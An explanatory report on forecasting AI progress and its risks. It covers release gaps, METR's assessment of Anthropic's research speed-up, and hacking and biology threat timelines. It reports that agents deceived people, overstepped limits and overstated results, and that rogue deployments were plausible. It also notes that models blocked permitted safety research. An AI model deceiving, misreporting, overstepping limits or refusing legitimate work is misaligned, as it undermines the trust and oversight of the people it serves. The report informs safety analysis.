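### Trends fitted to released models

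Many forecasts, including the one by Pimpale and colleagues, extend a trend through past models using the dates when the public could first use them. Those dates already include the release gap, so a forecaster who starts from such a trend should begin with the public date in the conversion above to avoid counting the gap twice. To estimate when a developer first has the capability internally, the forecaster has to subtract the gap.

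This correction works only while the gap stays the same. If the gap changes, so does the slope of the public trend:

speed of the public frontier = speed of the internal frontier × (1 − yearly growth of the gap),

with the gap measured in years. Suppose the internal frontier gains 14 ECI points a year and the release gap grows from 3 months to 6 over one year. The public frontier then gains only 14 × (1 − 0.25) = 10.5 points. Outsiders would see progress slow by a quarter although nothing had slowed inside the developers. If the gap later shrank back to 3 months within a year, the public frontier would gain 17.5 points in that year, which would look like a sudden acceleration.

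A hidden model can quickly make a forecast out of date, as happened during the expert panel's spring survey. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% reliability, by METR's measure, took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

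Most of the rise that the experts expected over eight months appeared within three weeks. But Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of the model for 55 days when the survey opened, so the 1.5-hour figure covered only models with published results.

### When to forecast each level separately

The conversion works best over short periods, for an ability that already exists and is available to buy. The first two terms are then known, and the forecaster only has to estimate when the ability will become cheap and when people will use it. Beyond a year or two, or when an important decision is pending, separate forecasts are usually better.

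A level that has its own data is also worth forecasting separately. Open-weight models have benchmark scores going back several years, so a forecaster can extrapolate directly from those scores and use the lag behind closed models as a check. For the typical chatbot user, the best approach is to predict which model the largest services will make the default for free accounts.

Effects on society need separate forecasts even when the capability forecast is good. AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to forecast AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's analysis, their median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench (1.1, against a result of 1.13) and FrontierMath (40%, against 40.7%). But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came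 from an outdated starting figure in the survey. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

These forecasters underestimated revenue growth and overestimated the growth of public concern, so no single adoption delay would have corrected both forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more.

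Separate forecasts can contradict each other, so the forecaster should compare them at the end. If the best home model is improving faster than the public frontier, extending both trends in straight lines will show it overtaking the frontier in some future year. That is impossible, because the public frontier includes every model that people can run at home. At least one trend must therefore change slope before that year, and the forecaster has to decide which.

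## Risks that depend on the strongest model inside a developer

A company could keep its best model private and still lose control of it, use it to speed up AI research, or gain so much power from it that nobody outside could restrain the company. These risks depend on how capable that model is and on the chips available to run it. The number of people using the company's public models doesn't directly affect them.

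In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe how internal deployment could lead to such harms. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They point out that an internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, and that companies have a strong incentive to use it for AI research, their scarcest and most valuable labour.

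### Agents at work inside a company

An agent that helps train models needs access to the company's code and chips. Stix and colleagues worry about a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a system to build its next model, or to replace the safety researchers who check that model, the system could gain more and more resources without anyone noticing. Delaney and Acharya add that an untrustworthy model could pass its flaws on to the models it helps train, and that a saboteur could cause the same problem deliberately. The number of copies also matters, because people cannot read everything a million agents do.

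Tests just before release come too late to prevent this, since staff may have been using the model for months. METR therefore favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals. Its first such assessment, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

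METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, and that their motive was to finish or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents completed software projects with easy-to-check results that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement.

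METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that Anthropic's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. This was only the reviewers' best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

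This light review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reassuring conclusion depends on what the models cannot yet do, so it becomes less reliable as models become more capable. How long it holds depends on how quickly the strongest internal models improve.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the most detailed outside study of that speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw results for unreleased models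 but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

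The acceleration is much harder to see from outside the developer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that interpretation. A forecaster who follows only public models could therefore miss a change in speed until well after it begins.

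When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Readers cannot check most of the case for the twofold estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld this material on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Its team did not fully agree on the estimate. One team member had declined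 a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's public account was slightly more cautious. Its August risk report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and stated that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from two, but a reader told "less than two" could easily have imagined a much lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

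### AI assistance or more experiments

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. But Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that companies also use computing power to run experiments, generate data and train models they never release. Anthropic could have expanded all of these without making its final training runs grow any faster.

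Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. Researchers with AI assistance have more ideas to test, so a sensible company gives them more chips to test them with. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company expands research computing by the same factor, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. AI then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and computing for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI assistance and 36% for computing.

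This split assumes that extra computing costs the same however much Anthropic buys. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since the company has to find more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, Anthropic would have expanded much less and AI's share would return to 80%. The split also depends on research computing having grown faster since October 2025 than before, because the earlier rate of progress relied on growing computing power too, but outsiders do not have the figures to check this.

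Even if Tadepalli is right, AI started the process by making the extra experiments worth running. The objection matters more for what happens next, because a company can give every researcher a better model in a day, but buying more chips takes months. If much of the acceleration depends on chips, a shortage or a rule limiting computing power for research could slow it down.

The dispute also affects estimates of how much AI must be helping individual researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works this out in stages. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Figures from earlier sections illustrate the method. If training computation normally grows fourfold a year and better methods add a sixfold gain, the total is 24-fold. Progress at twice that rate would be 24², or 576-fold. Training computation still supplies only fourfold, so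 better methods have to supply 144-fold, which is 2.8 years of their normal improvement in one year.

If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments does not change, labour has to increase by a factor of 2.8 squared, or almost eightfold. Cotra's range is four- to ninefold, which rises to about tenfold after allowing for easy ideas running out first. Anthropic's staff informally report twelvefold. But if research computing grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli suggests, labour would need to increase only 2.8-fold.

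Earlier estimates of the effect on researchers were mostly lower:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.
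- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code implies at least a doubling of researchers' effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed.
- A survey by METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work. They reported a threefold gain in speed, which METR expects to be higher than the gain in value.
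- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

If AI cannot speed up a fraction u of researchers' original working time, their overall speed-up can't exceed 1/u. The tenfold speed-up therefore requires that such work, including meetings and decisions about what to try next, took up no more than 10% of their original time. A 2.8-fold speed-up allows up to about 36%, which is easier to believe.

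### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. Progress need not keep accelerating, though, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the previous one. If the previous one doubled the speed of research, the next takes 25% less time, but if it raised the speed by only 20%, the next takes 25% longer. Whether progress accelerates depends on which case is closer to the truth.

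Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The Associated Press reported that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The details of that finding are redacted.

Tests of open-ended research are the best reason for doubt. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results. They were public models, and users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards block some AI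 research, so the best internal models may do better. But METR, which had much closer access to Anthropic, also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

Anthropic's own experiments point to the same weakness. Its agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one and closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. In another test, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of 129 cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher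 was about to take a wrong turn, so this does not show that the model's judgement is generally better than a researcher's.

Anthropic replies that new ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI can double the speed of research while remaining poor at choosing what to study, which fits both METR's estimate and Epoch's result. A twofold speed-up today would then be only weak evidence that AI could fully automate research, because full automation would leave no people to choose what to study.

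Better measurements may not settle the matter quickly. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers and may not hold for messier work. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with public models, whose research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

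### The cost of a constant lag

If research keeps speeding up, even a constant release gap will put outsiders further and further behind. *Model access for third-parties* forecasts that their disadvantage will grow from 2-fold to 60-fold. Outsiders here are safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI go well, not the general public or rival developers.

Let U(t) be the factor by which the best internal model at time t speeds up work. Outsiders who are d months behind have a disadvantage of

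U(t) / U(t − d).

If U doubles at regular intervals, this ratio stays the same for as long as d does. It grows only if the doublings come faster and faster. The forecast that the post uses, from the AI Futures model, has this feature:

| Date in the forecast | Speed-up from best internal AI | Disadvantage at 3 months' lag | Disadvantage at 6 months' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 1.4× | 1.9× |
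| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 25× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 20× | 190× |

The post's figure of 60 lies between the last two entries in the bottom row. For a lag of three to six months to put outsiders at a 60-fold disadvantage, the speed-up from AI would have to double every two to four weeks. The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in early November, doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, the same lag would put outsiders at a disadvantage of about 1.5-fold to 2.3-fold, and that disadvantage would not grow. These are informal estimates and people may have answered different questions, so they are a rough check at best. They support the post's starting figure of 2 much better than its final figure of 60.

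The table also overstates the gap for work that AI speeds up less than software research. An auditor may not need to match the company's research speed if the company shares its models and data. But the calculation leaves out models that are never released, for which the lag keeps growing.

Outsiders can be at a disadvantage even with a model on general sale. According to the post, safeguards were unlikely to hold them back much, but several safety researchers replied that they already did. One, at the research organisation Forethought, found that Fable 5 often refused to help review documents and think through strategy. OpenAI let METR test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, but permission to test a model does not necessarily include permission to use it for one's own research, which is the kind of access the post is mainly about.

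Price is another obstacle. The post's author thinks philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on computing if developers sold access to their best models without a markup. Safety researchers inside the companies may also lose access. One commenter warned that a leading company might restrict its strongest model to a small group of employees just when safety work matters most.

### A lead that nobody can check

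The same speed-up could give one company, or a few people inside it, an advantage over everyone else. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leader uses its best AI to do AI research and gets further ahead. Suppose a rival starts three months behind, and the leader works at double speed for a year while the rival's speed stays the same. Measured at the old rate, the leader makes 24 months of progress and the rival makes 12, so the rival ends up 15 months behind.

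Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gain power in this way without governments or the public noticing, and that this could gradually or suddenly disrupt democratic institutions. Secrecy is central to the danger because a government that doesn't know a model exists may not know that it needs to respond.

So far there is little sign that one developer is far ahead of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models well ahead of their public ones, and at the end of 2025 no developer had much more than a tenth of the world's working AI chips. If rivals speed up as well, the leader's advantage may not grow. Theft could also suddenly give that advantage to someone else. Delaney and Acharya worry that China could use a stolen research model on a larger scale than the company that made it, because China has more energy and is more willing to build.

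To turn a lead in software into power over the world, a company also needs factories, customers and permission to act, and outsiders control most of these. For example, in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected partners, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. The main constraint then became how fast people could fix them. This constraint limits the good a company can do alone, but someone who wanted to exploit the flaws would not have to wait for the repairs.

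Releasing every model immediately would reduce secrecy and spread the benefits, but it would also give attackers the model before defenders had prepared. Delaney and Acharya see the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms can use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A company can keep that buffer and still give auditors and safety researchers access to the model. But a commenter on the access post noted that anyone known to have special access becomes a target for hackers and spies.

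## Risks that depend on what attackers can obtain

A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers can't use a model that exists only inside a developer, and a closed model on general sale may refuse to help. To forecast this kind of risk, a forecaster needs to know how well the strongest model the criminal can obtain would do the harmful task:

attacker-available capability = max(O, C, S).

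O, C and S are levels of performance on the harmful task, not general scores such as the ECI. O is the performance of the best open-weight model without its safeguards, C is that of the best closed model with its safeguards in place, and S is that of a stolen model. S counts only for attackers who can steal a model, such as a well-funded intelligence agency, so the result differs between attackers.

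Safeguards do little to lower O. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer loses these options for good once it publishes the weights. Anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some models hardly refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given.

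Safeguards can make C much lower than what the same model could do without them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a test with requests for advanced security work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version on general sale, answered 1.5% of them, while a special version for vetted defenders answered 95%. When OpenAI removed the filters around Sol but left the model unchanged, Sol still answered only 2%. Most of its refusals therefore came from its training, which someone with the weights could undo.

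OpenAI also tested how often its models refuse when people try to get around the safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These percentages do not translate directly into capability, because one answer may be enough for a simple request, but a long attack needs many, and every attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

C can still be higher than O. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than closed models on general sale, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker who got past Opus 4.8's safeguards would have had the better tool. Attackers do use closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. A forecast based only on open-weight models would miss the added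 capability that attackers can get from closed ones.

### Time to prepare

Defenders can prepare in the months between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer. Delaney and Acharya used the term for the months before a model's release, but Toner's buffer is longer, lasting from when people can clearly see that a capability is coming until anyone can get it.

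Toner argues against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few very large data centres, because training the best model costs more every year. But a model that helps a beginner attack a power grid stays dangerous after better models appear, and it quickly gets cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear controls were enforceable only because real bombs require enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

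Toner does support temporary delays, such as keeping new frontier models closed for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm once a given capability has spread to a given extent, and argue that controlling the spread blocks useful applications and becomes less feasible as more developers appear. Unlike a delay, adaptation still reduces harm after the buffer ends.

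Toner acknowledges that the strategy can fail. Several new threats could arrive at once, or the necessary changes could take too long. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### From a lag to a deadline

Suppose a closed model with a dangerous capability goes on sale on date p, and open-weight models lag by L. Then

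defenders' deadline = p + L.

If a closed model goes on sale at time p and the lag is L, work that takes time W has to start by p + L − W. For example, if a hospital group needs nine months to replace its oldest systems and the lag is between four and seven months, it has to start two to five months before the closed model goes on sale, which it can only do by acting on a forecast of the frontier.

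Defenders should plan for a short lag rather than an average one. If every lag between four and seven months is equally likely, defences that take 5.5 months to prepare will be late half the time. To be late only one time in ten, they must be ready within 4.3 months. These figures also assume that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. If closed models' safeguards fail or someone steals their weights, the deadline comes earlier.

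### The lag in hacking

AISI measured the lag in hacking with two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of four months. The longer tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

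AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. A model may also get stuck on a range because it can't follow a long plan, rather than because it can't hack. AISI previously found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to have shrunk.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on a newer model, GLM-5.3, and an index of hacking benchmarks. This estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so it does not show that the lag grew again over the summer.

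AISI's estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models uses closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warns that the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

There has been one early test of this. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a warning from Andrew Strait, an AISI official, that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon match Mythos at hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of that length would end between 7 September and 7 November. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was due on 27 July, only 111 days after the announcement.

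Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Decoder describes K3, an open-weight model, as getting about halfway through the same network, but TechInformed reports that one attempt reached the end. By the loosest standard, finishing at least once, K3 caught up with Mythos Preview in under four months.

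K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76% with their safeguards off. Those models gained full control of the target, the most severe outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, but K3 never did. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar limit. K3 was far more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified success on the hardest set of tests. A deadline for "Mythos-level" hacking therefore means little unless the forecaster names the test.

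### A head start for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use Mythos Preview about two months before the public had a comparable model. The Decoder reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox and fixed 423 security issues in April, a record for the company. It also reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to several frontier models, found that three weeks of analysis with them matched a year of manual testing.

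Palo Alto Networks also forecast the length of the buffer. After Mythos launched, it expected attackers to have comparable models in six months. It later said this estimate had "accelerated significantly" but didn't give a new figure.

But most organisations are not on the list of partners. A small hospital benefits only after a partner repairs software the hospital uses and the hospital installs the update.

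### The December test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports a result from a much harder range. The range is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
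|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title are the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of that result.

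The models received a goal and no further help. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the test measured what an attacker could do with stolen weights or a future open-weight equivalent, not with an ordinary ChatGPT account. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other conditions. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for an attack. One standard Windows protection was off, and the machines lacked recent updates. The network was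 also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

A setup error may matter more than any of these. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about what a model can do inside a company network than about whether it can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

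AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a skilled person directing it could improve performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### When an open-weight model might match it

Defenders' time to prepare started running before AISI published its result, because GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, could already solve the network. The table adds the measured lags in hacking to three starting dates.

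| Closed model and starting date | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 7 Aug 2026 | 7 Oct 2026 | 7 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 3 Jan 2027 | 3 Mar 2027 | 3 Apr 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 17 Mar 2027 | 17 May 2027 | 17 June 2027 |

If the lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to solve this network between January and early April 2027. In early December, that was one to four months away. A defender who counted from AISI's announcement instead would set the deadline almost three months too late. The last row is for a model that can also solve the network as quickly and cheaply as GPT-6.2 Astra.

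There are good reasons to expect a longer wait than the four-month lag, which was measured on short tasks. This network required many hours of independent research, and open-weight models were further behind on long attacks. No open-weight model had shown that it could repeat the jump of April 2026 on every test. Their developers may also hold models back. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work.

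Other evidence points to a shorter wait. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. Scaffolding could also shorten the wait. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but cheap added software then closed the gap. Developers may also produce a strong hacking model while aiming for something else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had set out to build a better programming agent.

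An open-weight model could be dangerous without matching Astra's perfect record. If it succeeded on one network in ten, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of getting into at least one. January is therefore a sensible date for defenders to plan for, even though the model may well arrive later.

### Biological weapons

Models could also help someone make a biological weapon. The skill an attacker needs for hacking changes as defenders repair software, but the danger threshold in biology is closer to fixed. A model that can guide an unskilled person through making a known pathogen stays dangerous however far the frontier advances. Forecasting this threat therefore depends on predicting when the first open-weight model will cross that threshold, and how far that model later falls behind the frontier makes little difference.

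AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperformed experts with PhDs on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Open-weight models seem to be close behind. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on its hacking and biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in its comparison.

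These tests measure knowledge and advice, but an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Better evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. Leading companies have started to run them, which Toner welcomes. A trial on a closed model can also give early warning about open-weight models. If it finds a large effect, open-weight models may offer similar help without safeguards once they catch up.

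Running a model locally also removes a chance to catch an attacker early. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can monitor how such a model is used, including for signs of weapons work. With a closed model, a suspicious series of questions might lead the developer to an attacker long before an attack.

The defences are slow to put in place because many of them are physical. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. While a software company can release a fix in days, a government may need years to build a vaccine plant. A buffer of four to eight months is much too short for that, so preparation has to begin on the basis of a forecast. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, citing an OpenAI document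 that described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

Few people attempt biological attacks, so a period without one is weak evidence about the risk. If open-weight models raised the chance of a serious attack from 1% a year to 3%, the chance of seeing no attack in two years would fall only from 98% to 94%. Hacking is so common that defenders can learn within months whether attacks are increasing. In biology, they have to rely on tests of the models and of the people who use them.

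### Whether attackers need a better model

One objection to all these deadlines is that attackers seldom lack a good enough model. They already know how to exploit weak passwords and old software, which many victims have not fixed. Criminals may also care more about collecting a ransom without being caught than about using the newest method. If so, attacks may not change much when an open-weight model matches Astra.

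For several months, the evidence supported this view. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been publishing patches at a record rate since June, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still had not seen one in early November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

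On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or closed ones bought from illegal resellers. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker had lacked. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice could have prevented almost all of the rise.

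So access to models matters, even though the objection is right about peak capability. AI has saved attackers labour because the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes the same distinction, expecting AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not attackers' goals. For common crime, a forecaster should therefore track how much it costs to run an adequate model.

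AISI estimates that a long run on one of its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $1,000, someone could run Opus about 12 times or V4 Pro about 840 times. V4 Pro gets less far on each run, but against thousands of poorly protected targets, the number of attempts may matter more than how far each one gets.

Frontier capability still matters for well-protected targets, such as a bank or a power company, where familiar methods fail. The December test provides evidence about those targets, while the NCSC's report on recent attacks provides little. "Marked rise" is also too vague to show how much of the increase comes from better models rather than better reporting.

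### Whether defenders gain more

Another objection is that defenders will always have the stronger model. If defenders get the best closed models months before attackers have anything comparable, they can find and repair flaws first. The record number of repairs supports this. According to Martin's November report on the NCSC's annual review, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

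Finding a flaw helps only if the repair reaches the machines in time. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on date d, the software maker needs time s to write a repair, and users need time u to install it. The defender wins if

d + s + u < the date when attackers can exploit the flaw.

Defenders with a four-month head start stay ahead of attackers if they can develop and install a fix in less than four months. Browsers and phones that update themselves can easily meet this deadline, but a factory whose machines run for years without a pause may not.

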